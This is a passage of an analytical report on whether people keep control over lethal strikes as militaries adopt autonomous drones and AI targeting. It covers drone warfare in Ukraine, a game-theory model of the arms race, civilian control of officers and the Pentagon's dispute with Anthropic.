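Defenders of these systems reply that people make terrible mistakes without automation too. The Vincennes crew would have spared the airliner if they had believed their computer. Hawley criticizes Patriot but thinks highly automated defenses are necessary against large missile attacks, which could overwhelm operators who insist on controlling every shot. The Israeli army argues that its tools have made strikes more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

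Software could also make approval more demanding. A targeting system could block a target from going to approval until somebody has compared it with a recent image, and could display every analyst's note about the site. These checks might have prevented the strike on Minab if the reports about the missed note are right. The system could also hide its recommendation until the officer has recorded an independent judgment, as the cadets had to do.

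The Cove proposes procedures that units could adopt without new software. An operator would read out the AI's recommendation and confidence, the model and the source of its data, and the commander would have to acknowledge each one. A second officer would have to approve strikes above a set level of risk. A military lawyer would ask the commander, "If you had ten more seconds, what would you ask before authorisation?"

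All of these checks take time that commanders hope to save, and they work only if commanders do not waive them. If CNN's sources are right, the American military already had warnings to re-verify old intelligence before the strike on Minab, and officials bypassed them. Hawley holds up nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks as models, because their crews stay wary of error even when nothing has gone wrong for a long time. Some of these communities had to build subcultures that put them at odds with the rest of their service. Patriot units had not built such a culture by 2017, fourteen years after the shootdowns.

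## How does an arms race weaken the norm?

Patriot crews switched to automatic mode in 1991 because of the speed of Iraq's missiles, not a change of principle. An enemy can also push an armed force toward delegation by jamming the link between drones and their operators, or by fighting on a scale that requires more drones than the force has people to fly. The force's leaders may also delegate because they fear the enemy already has.

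### Speed, jamming, numbers and fear

Speed mainly threatens the approval step. Software can find, identify and propose a target in seconds, so the person who approves the strike becomes the slowest part of the process. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defense ministry's AI center, expects AI systems to outpace people eventually. He asked, "how do we keep up with making decisions that autonomous systems propose?", according to Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine’s defence AI chief predicts new paradigm of warfare* (2026). Commanders can respond by shortening each check or by letting the attack go ahead unless somebody objects. Marina Miron, a researcher at King's College London, said in Dominican Republic Post's *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera, that commanders under time pressure often do what the AI suggests, even when a person keeps the final say.

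Jamming can shift steps of an attack from the operator to the drone, starting with engagement. An operator picks a vehicle, the video cuts out during the dive, and the drone finishes the attack by itself. The Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood, works this way, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Its software follows a moving object that stands out from the background, without recognizing what the object is. But if jamming cuts the link ten miles from the target, no operator can pick a target, and the drone can either fly to preset coordinates or identify, select and engage a target by itself. Both armies also steer drones through fiber-optic cable, which jammers can't affect, but the cable adds weight and reduces range.

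A shortage of operators creates pressure to automate the earlier steps. According to CSIS, a single strike by a first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its camera, takes three to six people. The team includes a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who authorizes the strike. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and drone pilots have become prime targets. Software can take over watching video to find and identify targets. Automating target selection could further reduce the number of people needed. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a developer for Ukraine's National Guard says one person could control strikes on several targets at once. That person might still approve the attack as a whole while software assigns each drone its own target.

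Fear influences the ministers and generals who write the rules, long before any crew launches a drone. It weakens their commitment to the approval step, because they can give that up with a signature. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander in chief, has warned that his country has until 2027 to master autonomous drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*. CSIS tells American readers that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture." Unlike jamming, fear depends only on what officials believe about the enemy, not on what the enemy does.

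### The race as a game

A simple game can illustrate how these pressures act on a norm. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters much. Two rival armed forces each decide whether to keep human approval of strikes or delegate it to machines. If both keep approval, each gets 3. If only one delegates, it gets 4 because it is faster, and the other gets 1. If both delegate, neither has an advantage, and each gets 2 rather than 3 because the war is faster and harder to stop.

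With these payoffs, each side does better by delegating, whether the other side delegates (2 rather than 1) or not (4 rather than 3). Both therefore delegate and get 2, although each would have got 3 if neither had delegated.

Now suppose officers dislike delegating enough to lower its value to their own side by c. They might resign, refuse to use the weapons, or lose respect for their leaders. Keeping approval is then better against a rival that keeps it if 3 > 4 − c, and better against a rival that delegates if 1 > 2 − c. Both conditions reduce to c > 1, so the norm holds whatever the rival does if c is greater than 1.

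This result depends on a side suffering only modestly if it keeps human approval while its rival delegates. If that side could lose the war, its payoff might be −1 instead of 1.

| Our choice | Rival keeps approval | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep approval | 3 | −1 |
| Delegate | 4 − c | 2 − c |

Let p be our side's estimate of the chance that the rival delegates. Keeping approval is worth 3(1 − p) − p on average, which is 3 − 4p. Delegating is worth (4 − c)(1 − p) + (2 − c)p, which is 4 − 2p − c. Keeping approval is better only if c > 1 + 2p.

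If c is 2, the norm holds as long as p is below one half, so the same officers, with the same convictions, would keep approval if they thought the chance of the rival delegating was 40 percent and abandon it at 60 percent. There are then two outcomes in which neither side wants to switch alone. Either both keep approval and each gets 3, or both delegate and each gets 0. Fear that the rival will delegate could move them from the first outcome to the second even if neither had wanted to delegate.

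If our side were certain that the rival would delegate, our norm would hold only if its cost were above 3. The rival's own norm therefore matters too. A rival whose norm had a cost of 0.5 would delegate whatever it expected us to do, and once we understood this, a cost of 2 would no longer be enough to keep us from delegating.

The game leaves out at least one option, defending against autonomous weapons without copying them. Selva suggested something like this in his 2017 testimony when he said the United States should study such weapons for vulnerabilities it could exploit. If good defenses raised the payoff for keeping approval against a delegating rival from −1 back to 1, a cost above 1 would again be enough to sustain the norm.

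### Who approves strikes in Ukraine

The war between Russia and Ukraine resembles the harsher version of the game, at least for Ukraine. *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*, by Gatopoulos and Arhirova, quotes Tsvok telling the Associated Press that AI was about "our survival." If the norm breaks down under this kind of pressure, it should do so in this war.

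Ukraine's official principle is to keep a human in the loop for combat decisions. Tsvok said in the same interview that the goal was "not about reaching 100% autonomy." Ukrainian soldiers still said in October 2026 that people make the decision to attack, according to Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026). Software recognizes and tracks targets, analyzes drone footage and steers drones through the last part of the flight. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that these systems typically do not find, select and engage targets by themselves.

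In most Russian strikes, a person seems to choose the target before software takes over. For the Lancet, a loitering munition, a reconnaissance drone finds possible targets and people at a ground station choose one. The Lancet then flies to it. One operator described switching on an AI aid for the final approach that "takes over and does the job." With the standard Molniya, a foam-and-plywood drone, the operator also picks the target before the software takes over. CSIS cites reports of about 2,200 launches of the newer Molniya-2 in September 2025 alone, compared with about 400 Lancet launches.

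Both armies are also building command software, called Delta in Ukraine and Svod in Russia, that links drones, maps and artillery. A drone spots something, the software works out its position and alerts the nearest artillery unit, and a commander receives options to choose from. Both sides say that this keeps a human in the loop. Miron said it was "impossible to find out" how far that is true.

Ukraine has broken its own principle at least once, if a drone maker's account is right. In 2024, Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters toward the front near Bakhmut, instructed to destroy everything they encountered, and the drones killed two Russian soldiers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), summarizing a New Scientist report. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," said the maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled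 ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). He has a commercial reason to advertise such a result. The test was reportedly not repeated, and it isn't known whether Ukrainian officers stopped because they objected or because the drones weren't good enough.

Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defense minister, told the New York Times in July 2026 that Ukraine was also testing AI that selects its own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Nobody had reported deaths from those tests by late August, according to *NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of the newspaper's findings.

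### The V2U and the gas station

Russia has gone further with the V2U, a loitering munition with a warhead of up to three kilograms. Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of it on June 9, 2025, and Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) called it a significant step "if these reports are true." A Ukrainian who tracks Russian drones on Telegram counted 30 to 50 V2U flights a day in May 2025, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*.

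The V2U navigates without satellites by comparing its camera feed with stored pictures of the terrain. Software on a small onboard Nvidia computer recognizes objects such as vehicles. Early versions let an operator take over by video link through a Ukrainian mobile SIM card, according to United24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia’s AI-powered V2U strike drone*. CSIS reports that drones recovered in June and July 2025 still had modems, but those recovered in October and November had no means of communication. Once a drone without communications is in the air, nobody can choose its target, approve the strike or call it off.

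The evidence about the earlier drones is less certain. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route when they detected a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS interprets this as the drones choosing their own targets as a group. But the drones still had modems then, so an operator might have redirected them. CSIS also suggests that the drones recognize one another by markings painted on their wings, but says this is an inference.

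The best-documented autonomous strike on civilians killed three Ukrainians in July 2026. Russian operators programmed a Molniya drone to fly to a particular gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that the drone chose its exact target by itself as it approached, probably propane tanks, then hit a wall and exploded. It was flying in a group of about six drones, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found an unencrypted Nvidia computer with terrain images and code showing which kinds of objects the drone had learned to attack. Ukrainian officials supplied most of this evidence, though reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones and Nvidia confirmed what the computers were.

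These deaths were reportedly the first of their kind. They may only be the first that investigators could trace to the software, since CSIS says Russia kept developing the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties."

The phrase "guided entirely by AI" also overstates the Zaporizhzhia drone's freedom, since people chose the gas station and the drone chose only what to hit there. A lawyer could argue that the station was the target and the drone only picked the point of impact, which would make it semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Without AI, the Russians may have used a drone that flew blindly to preset coordinates, with no pilot to see who was standing there. Some experts argue that future weapons should be required to have AI because it can at least detect who is there before a strike. That is little reassurance here, because the Russian operators had sent the drone to attack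 a gas station in a city.

### Has anybody fielded full autonomy?

Published claims conflict on whether fully autonomous weapons have been fielded. Euromaidan Press interviewed more than a dozen developers, drone makers, military insiders and analysts in spring 2026 and concluded that such weapons "don't exist yet." According to CSIS's study of Russia, the country has "likely fielded" one. *Defining Autonomy*, another CSIS paper, states both that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems."

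Much of the disagreement is over definitions. CSIS sets a high bar for end-to-end autonomy: people give the machine only a goal, and it does everything else itself, from working out a path without satellite navigation to locating and recognizing the target and deciding on the method of attack. Nobody has shown that a drone can do all this dependably. The Pentagon's definition requires only that a machine select and engage targets. A V2U drone with no modem that picks out vehicles by itself meets that definition, even if it often chooses badly.

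The claims also differ on scale and date. One of Euromaidan Press's own sources said that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. The Zaporizhzhia strike and the first reports of the 2024 Ukrainian test came after those interviews. In June 2025, before the V2U lost its modem, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator.

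| Weapon | What people decided | What the machine decided | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet (Russia) | The target | How to fly the final approach | Good; operators and specialists agree |
| Standard Molniya (Russia) | The target | How to follow it if the link fails | Good; in mass use |
| Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut, 2024 (Ukraine) | The area | Whom and what to attack | Weak; a manufacturer's account |
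| V2U without a modem, late 2025 (Russia) | Where to send it | Which target to attack | Fairly good; wreckage shows no link |
| Molniya with Nvidia computer, 2026 (Russia) | The gas station | What to hit there | Good on the software; from Ukrainian officials |

The most reasonable reading is that Russia has almost certainly used autonomous weapons, as the Pentagon defines them, in combat, and Ukraine has at least tested them there, but people still choose the targets in the great majority of strikes. Over four years of full-scale war, machines have taken over engagement on a large scale, but target selection and approval only in a small share of strikes.

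### Bad software and commanders who want control

That result may reflect the limits of the technology rather than the norm. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, drones using AI regularly missed targets that human pilots could spot, although the developers had plenty of footage of Russian tanks to train on. Snow can confuse software that has not been trained on it. After Ukraine's Spiderweb operation against Russian air bases, Russia put different paint and tires on its aircraft so that drones would not recognize them. The founder of a German company that works with Ukraine said its model identified Russian targets with more than 80 percent certainty, which is less than the soldiers in Mezzacappa and colleagues' survey wanted.

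Euromaidan Press found that many Ukrainians, and even Russians, were wary of autonomous weapons, especially if mistakes could mean friendly fire. Commanders also can no longer direct an attack once the drones are operating on their own. If the account of the seven V2Us is right, a commander who wanted the original target destroyed didn't get that result.

In the game, an unreliable weapon gives each side a second reason not to delegate. If r is the harm that the weapon does to its own side, a side keeps approval when c + r > 1 + 2p. With c at 2 and r at 1, both sides would keep approval unless they were certain that the rival delegates. If engineers fixed the weapon and r fell to zero, each side would keep approval only if p were below one half. An army with c at 0.5 and r at 2.5 would behave the same way as the first until the software improved, and would then delegate at once. Present restraint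 in Ukraine and Russia is therefore weak evidence of how strongly either officer corps believes that people should decide whom to kill.

The fear of friendly fire also protects some people better than others. Along the front, where the two armies are close together, an indiscriminate drone endangers the troops who launched it. Miles behind the front, there are no Russian troops for a Russian drone to hit by mistake, and the victims of its errors are Ukrainian. That fear would not have protected the people at the gas station. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will push human targeting aside completely. That seems most likely in attacks on cities and supply routes, where software errors are least likely to harm a commander's own troops.

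### What American officials and officers have said about rivals

Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense who later dropped the Navy's strike drone, argued in a December 2015 speech that authoritarian governments see people as the weak link and would naturally turn to fully automated weapons. As evidence, he said the Soviet Union had planned to automate its "reconnaissance-strike complex," a network linking sensors to long-range weapons. Work, a retired Marine colonel, thought the American advantage lay in combining machines with capable people.

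In March 2016, Work said that the United States might face a competitor more willing to delegate authority to machines, and would then have to decide how best to compete. He also ruled out delegating lethal authority, except where events moved faster than people could react. His position almost matches the structure of the game, because he had a norm, said that it might not hold against a rival without one, and declined to say what would happen then.

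In his statements to the press and the Senate in 2016 and 2017, Selva put more weight on the norm than on competition with rivals. The emphasis had shifted by 2021, when General John Murray, who led the Army's modernization command, asked an audience at West Point whether a person could make a hundred separate decisions against a swarm of drones, and whether a human in the loop was even necessary. Murray was talking about defense against machines, where officers had long accepted automation. That same year, Work made an argument that no longer depended on what rivals did, calling it a moral imperative to at least explore whether autonomous weapons would make fewer mistakes than people.

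The Pentagon's 2023 program to field thousands of autonomous vehicles was meant to keep pace with China. Bajak (2023) reports in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that officials insisted humans would always be in control, while experts expected faster data processing to reduce people to supervisors. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics center, said of the Pentagon's systems at the time, "There's no AI running around on its own."

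During the war with Iran in March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the Middle East, similarly promised that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. He also praised AI tools for reducing work that had taken hours or days to seconds. Over ten years, senior officers hardly changed their public commitment to a human decision, but they became much more enthusiastic about speed, which makes that decision harder to make properly. A few prominent statements are poor evidence of what the officer corps thinks, and senior officers have good reason to repeat official policy. Lushenko's experiment also found that officers did not trust a technology more when a rival had it.

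### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre, who responded to Selva's testimony in 2017, disputes the label "arms race." In his 2021 essay *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, he argued that an arms race normally involves rivals raising their military spending unusually fast in response to each other, whereas military spending on AI was still a small part of defense budgets. AI is also a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than battleships. Scharre still feared that countries would skimp on testing to field systems first, and that combat might eventually become too fast for people to control.

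His point about spending looks weaker now, at least for American drones. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for fiscal 2027 was roughly $54 billion. His worry about testing seems more justified, because Russia has been testing autonomous drones on a Ukrainian city since May 2026.

Calling the competition an arms race can also do harm by itself. Officials who believe they are in a race will assume that the rival is racing too, even without evidence. *Defining Autonomy* urges the United States to start experimenting because Russia is learning from every engagement, though it recommends doing so in training and exercises that Americans control.

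The history of drones in Ukraine also fits the idea of an arms race only partly. Ukraine's test near Bakhmut, if it happened as described, came before the first known V2U strikes, so it can't have been a response to them. Russian engineers removed the V2U's modem when Ukrainian jamming made radio links unreliable, and they would have had the same reason to remove it if Ukraine had promised never to delegate lethal decisions. Speed, jamming and a shortage of pilots push toward delegation even against an enemy whose officers approve every strike. Fear is the only pressure that depends on what the enemy's machines may decide, so reassuring each side about the other's restraint would relieve only fear.

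## Can political leaders override the profession?

A defense secretary who fears that rivals will delegate lethal decisions to machines first can order American forces to delegate them too. Officers who object also believe that elected civilians should make policy, so they cannot simply refuse. Their norm about killing can prevent delegation only where leaders leave the choice to officers or where the order is unlawful.

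### Working and shirking

In *Armed Servants* (2003), the political scientist Peter Feaver analyzed civilian control of the military as a relationship between an employer and an employee. Civilians give the orders, but soldiers know more about the job and civilians cannot watch everything they do. Officers are "working" when they do what civilians want in the way civilians want it, and "shirking" when they pursue their own preferences instead. An officer can shirk by demanding another study, inflating a cost estimate, leaking a plan, or carrying it out so slowly that it is left to the next administration. Officers who argue against a plan before civilians decide on it are not shirking.

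Feaver's concept of shirking is a problem for anyone who hopes officers will hold back autonomous weapons. Officers who require extra testing, keep target lists narrow or hesitate to use a weapon are exercising ordinary professional judgment as long as civilians have left those matters to them. If they do the same things after civilians have decided otherwise, they are shirking. Feaver holds that civilians have "the right to be wrong," so this is true even when the officers' judgment is better.

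Andrew Milburn, a Marine officer, argued in a 2010 article for *Joint Force Quarterly* that an officer must sometimes disobey a legal order that is deeply immoral. Critics usually reply that an officer corps that chooses which lawful orders to follow has become a political power of its own. Few officers defend Milburn's position in public, and one who acted on it would still face a court-martial.

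In Feaver's theory, officers decide whether to shirk partly by estimating their chance of being caught and the likely punishment. To use invented numbers, suppose an officer values delaying an autonomous weapon at 2 and would lose 10 if superiors noticed and punished the delay. If the chance of punishment is one in ten, the expected loss is 1, so the officer delays. If the chance rises to one in two, the expected loss is 5, so the officer approves the weapon despite valuing delay as much as before.

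Civilian leaders can override military officers without persuading them, by monitoring them more closely, punishing them more harshly, or giving the decision to people who already agree. The Trump administration has done some of each since 2025, though Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has usually given reasons unrelated to delegating lethal decisions to machines.

### Which orders an officer may refuse

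American military law presumes that an order is lawful, and anyone who disobeys it bears the risk of being wrong. The presumption doesn't apply to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Under the *Manual for Courts-Martial*, the rulebook for military trials, conscience and personal philosophy do not excuse disobeying an otherwise lawful order.

The crew of the brigade's loitering munition must refuse if a colonel, knowing that the weapon cannot distinguish fighters from shoppers, orders them to release it without a radio link over a crowded market. But they must obey an order to supervise the weapon instead of approving each target, however strongly they feel that a person should choose, because no American statute or treaty forbids a machine to select a target.

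Directive 3000.09 gives the crew one more argument. It bars commanders from using a weapon in an unapproved autonomous mode, and an order that contradicts a higher order may be unlawful. But the defense secretary can remove this argument by approving the mode or rewriting the directive.

The duty to refuse also depends on what a soldier knows. A crew can recognize an order to shoot prisoners as criminal, but it can't tell by looking at a munition how often it mistakes ambulances for troop carriers. The crew needs testers to measure that rate and a lawyer to explain whether it makes an attack indiscriminate.

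Even restating the duty has become risky. In November 2025, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and five other Democrats in Congress released a video reminding troops that they can refuse illegal orders. Hegseth censured Kelly in January 2026 and moved to reduce his retirement rank and pay, but a federal judge blocked him in February. Most retired officers would probably find it harder to fight such a penalty, since they have neither a Senate seat nor the money for a long lawsuit. Kelly later wrote the bill on human responsibility that the Senate committee partly adopted.

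### Fewer lawyers, testers and civilian-harm staff

In February 2025, the same evening Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Hegseth announced that he was replacing the judge advocates general of the Army, Navy and Air Force, the services' top uniformed lawyers. Their staffs review whether new weapons are lawful and advise commanders on strikes. Hegseth told reporters that he didn't want lawyers who acted as "roadblocks" to the president's orders.

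The dismissals left the offices in place, and Congress has forbidden anyone in the department to interfere with these lawyers' independent advice. The successors can still write that a weapon or an attack would be unlawful. But they know their predecessors were dismissed, which in Feaver's terms gives them more reason to expect punishment for saying so. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the one officer with a veto in the senior review of autonomous weapons, is in the same position because a president can dismiss the vice chairman too.

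Hegseth cut the operational testing office in May 2025 to 46 people, about half its previous staff, calling some of its work redundant. For fiscal 2027 the administration proposed a two-thirds budget cut, according to Arms Control Today. The office's director cannot veto a weapon, but by law a major program can't go into full production until the director has reported on its tests, and Congress reads those reports. With half the staff, the office can watch fewer tests, so an officer who suspects that a weapon is unreliable will have less independent evidence to cite. Reliability was the officers' most common concern in the surveys, so these cuts may weaken the brake more than the dismissal of the lawyers did.

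The Pentagon also moved in early 2025 to close the offices that carried out its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm, including a center that Congress had required. Their staff could not stop a strike, but they studied how earlier strikes had killed civilians and advised commands on avoiding such deaths. Nobody has shown that a full staff would have caught the outdated entry for the school in Minab, but checking what stands next to a target was part of their work.

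### "Any lawful use"

Hegseth's January 2026 memo on AI strategy called for "Military AI Dominance" and directed the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, so that suppliers could not forbid uses the law allows. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfectly aligned AI, and created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board could waive many testing rules that rest on policy alone, though it is unclear whether it could set aside Directive 3000.09.

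Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) went further, stating that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. The word "apparently" matters because the directive was still in force in June, when Trump ordered a new version. Hegseth therefore more likely left the phrase out than repealed the requirement, though officials can still infer from the omission what their superiors want.

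The contract terms mostly took a veto away from companies. A commander can still decline to use an AI model with weapons unless a superior orders otherwise. But companies had been one of the few bodies outside the chain of command that could refuse, as one did in February.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic relaxed some of its terms for national security customers but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, 2026, and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses." Amodei refused on February 26.

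The next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created mainly to guard against sabotage and spying. The Pentagon canceled its contracts, began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. A court order of April 8, reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), calls the company's refusal on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare "the impetus for the determination."

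Anthropic's position was narrower than a moral ban. Amodei argued in February that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but allowed that such weapons might one day be important for defense. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, said in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that he objected only to Anthropic's phrase "fully autonomous weapons," because "nobody knows what they mean." The phrase might or might not cover a drone that finishes its dive after jamming cuts its link to the operator.

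The red line also left many uses unrestricted. Claude was reportedly part of the Maven system that suggested targets in Iran the day after Trump's order. Several civil rights groups argued in a brief supporting neither side that this use was already illegal because it gave people too little time to judge whether the proposed targets were lawful (summarized in Lima-Strong and Hendrix, *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon*, 2026).

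OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon almost at once. The company says the contract bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to choose each target, and the department can rewrite its policy, so the Pentagon largely decides how much this clause forbids.

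Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. A federal judge in California ruled in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's evidence as "slim."

The appeals court in Washington, D.C., sided with the government on the other designation. In April it declined to suspend the designation, weighing a limited financial loss to one company against having judges manage the supply of AI "during an active military conflict." On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one, which Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress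 any limits on his authority," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.

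### What retired officers said

Serving officers could not easily comment, but retired ones did. Nearly two dozen former senior military leaders, including several former civilian secretaries of the Navy and Air Force, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in California. Newsday lists Michael Hayden, a retired Air Force general and former CIA director, and Thad Allen, a retired Coast Guard admiral, among the retired military chiefs. The group accused civilian leaders of misusing national security powers as "retribution against a private company" and warned that the designation could deprive troops of the best technology.

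The arguments that Lima-Strong and Hendrix report from this brief concern the rule of law and military readiness, and none is that a person must decide whom to kill. An open letter signed by Hayden and the retired vice admiral Donald Arthur came closer to that argument. It defended concern about fully autonomous weapons as mainstream, according to Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon's Tactics*, but its main complaint was again that the government had used a power meant for foreign adversaries against an American company.

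Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, wrote that no large language model "in its current form" belongs in a fully lethal autonomous weapon, and called the idea of using one "ludicrous." Marcus reprinted his comments in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*. Like Amodei's, Shanahan's wording does not rule out using a better model.

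Robert Dees, a retired Army major general, took the Pentagon's side. In *A retired general's warning*, Dees (2026) objected that buying closed models gives "a small number of unaccountable private firms" a veto over how the country fights. He wanted the government to invest in open models that it can inspect and modify. He wrote that debates about autonomy and targeting are legitimate and that elected officials and military leaders should lead them, but he did not ask for fewer limits on autonomy.

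Dees was writing about who should decide and Shanahan about what current software can do, so both could be right. Hardly any of these retired officers defended the principle that a machine should never make the decision to kill, although they no longer had promotions to lose.

### Counting delays as a risk

The counter-drone memo that Hegseth issued on September 28 and corrected on November 5 concerns the officials who approve equipment, including lawyers, safety reviewers and specialists who allocate radio frequencies. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the November version requires senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a Pentagon task force.

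The reviewers keep their authority, but the people responsible for getting counter-drone weapons into use now track refusals. This is the closer monitoring that Feaver described. DefenseScoop's reports mention no similar record of approvals that later cause accidents, so careless reviewers may go uncounted while cautious ones are recorded.

The November version also changed the route for legal advice. Components must now send finished legal reviews to the department's lawyers through the task force's own legal adviser, and Hegseth deleted a line about coordinating a fielding review with a deputy general counsel. The department's lawyers can still object, but the task force sees the reviews first. The reason for the change is not public.

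Few officers would object on principle to counter-drone systems, since most of them destroy or jam machines, and Directive 3000.09 exempts many supervised defenses from senior review. But Hegseth could apply the same rule to requests for offensive autonomous weapons. An under secretary or vice chairman who wanted another month of tests would then have to record the delay as a risk.

### From Replicator to Autonomous Warfare Command

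| Date | Body | Money | What it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Replicator | About $1 billion over two years | Fielding thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years |
| Late 2025 | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $225 million at first; roughly $54 billion requested for fiscal 2027 | Taking over and expanding that work |
| June 2026 | A single manager for unmanned systems | Not separately announced | Overseeing drone and counter-drone programs |
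| September 2026 | Project Agincourt | Not separately announced | Preparing the new command |
| October 2027 (planned) | Autonomous Warfare Command | Part of $74 billion requested for drones and counter-drone technology | Buying, testing and fielding autonomous systems for all services |

The group's requested budget is 240 times its original budget. The $74 billion figure, which Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) attributes to a Wall Street Journal report, covers a wider range of equipment. Both figures are requests, and Congress decides how much to provide.

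Replicator depended heavily on the services to buy and operate its systems, and it reportedly delivered hundreds by its deadline instead of thousands. Hegseth has since moved control upward. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Hegseth had issued a memo ordering the creation of the single manager's post. Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead Project Agincourt, report directly to Hegseth.

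The new command is to have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities," according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). American services normally recruit, train and equip forces, and combatant commands then use them in war. Special Operations Command is unusual because it also buys some of its own equipment, and the new command would apparently resemble it. According to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026), each service will also set up a component of the command.

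The services' strongest means of resisting a weapon has been to leave it out of their budgets, as the Navy did when it replaced its strike drone with a tanker. An admiral could not so easily do the same to a drone paid for by a separate command under another four-star officer. Such a command would therefore weaken resistance based on attachment to crewed ships and aircraft, which makes up most of the resistance on record.

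Hegseth has also ordered new career fields for robotics and autonomy in each military department. In Stephen Rosen's theory, promotion routes like these change an armed force from within. Officers who spend twenty years in the new specialty will probably be less inclined than fighter pilots to doubt the technology. They could also become its most demanding critics, as nuclear submariners are of reactors, if the command rewards them for finding faults.

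Hegseth also plans to cut the number of generals and admirals by 20 percent. He may only want a smaller headquarters staff, but senior officers who hope to keep their jobs have a reason to avoid looking obstructive.

Congress has some say, because a new combatant command needs a law. The Senate committee's defense bill proposes a similar command for robotics and autonomous systems, so the idea has support beyond the administration. In a November 30 memo, West and Strasiser said they planned to consult Congress on the command's powers by December 31. They added that if Congress doesn't pass legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary," Vincent reported.

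### The administration's case

The administration argues that these decisions belong with the chain of command because commanders answer to the secretary, who answers to an elected president, while nobody elected Anthropic. After the April ruling, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, likewise wrote that control over military operations lies with the president and the department, "not a tech company," according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. In NSPM-11, Trump also placed accountability for AI with commanders and required agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly restrict its use.

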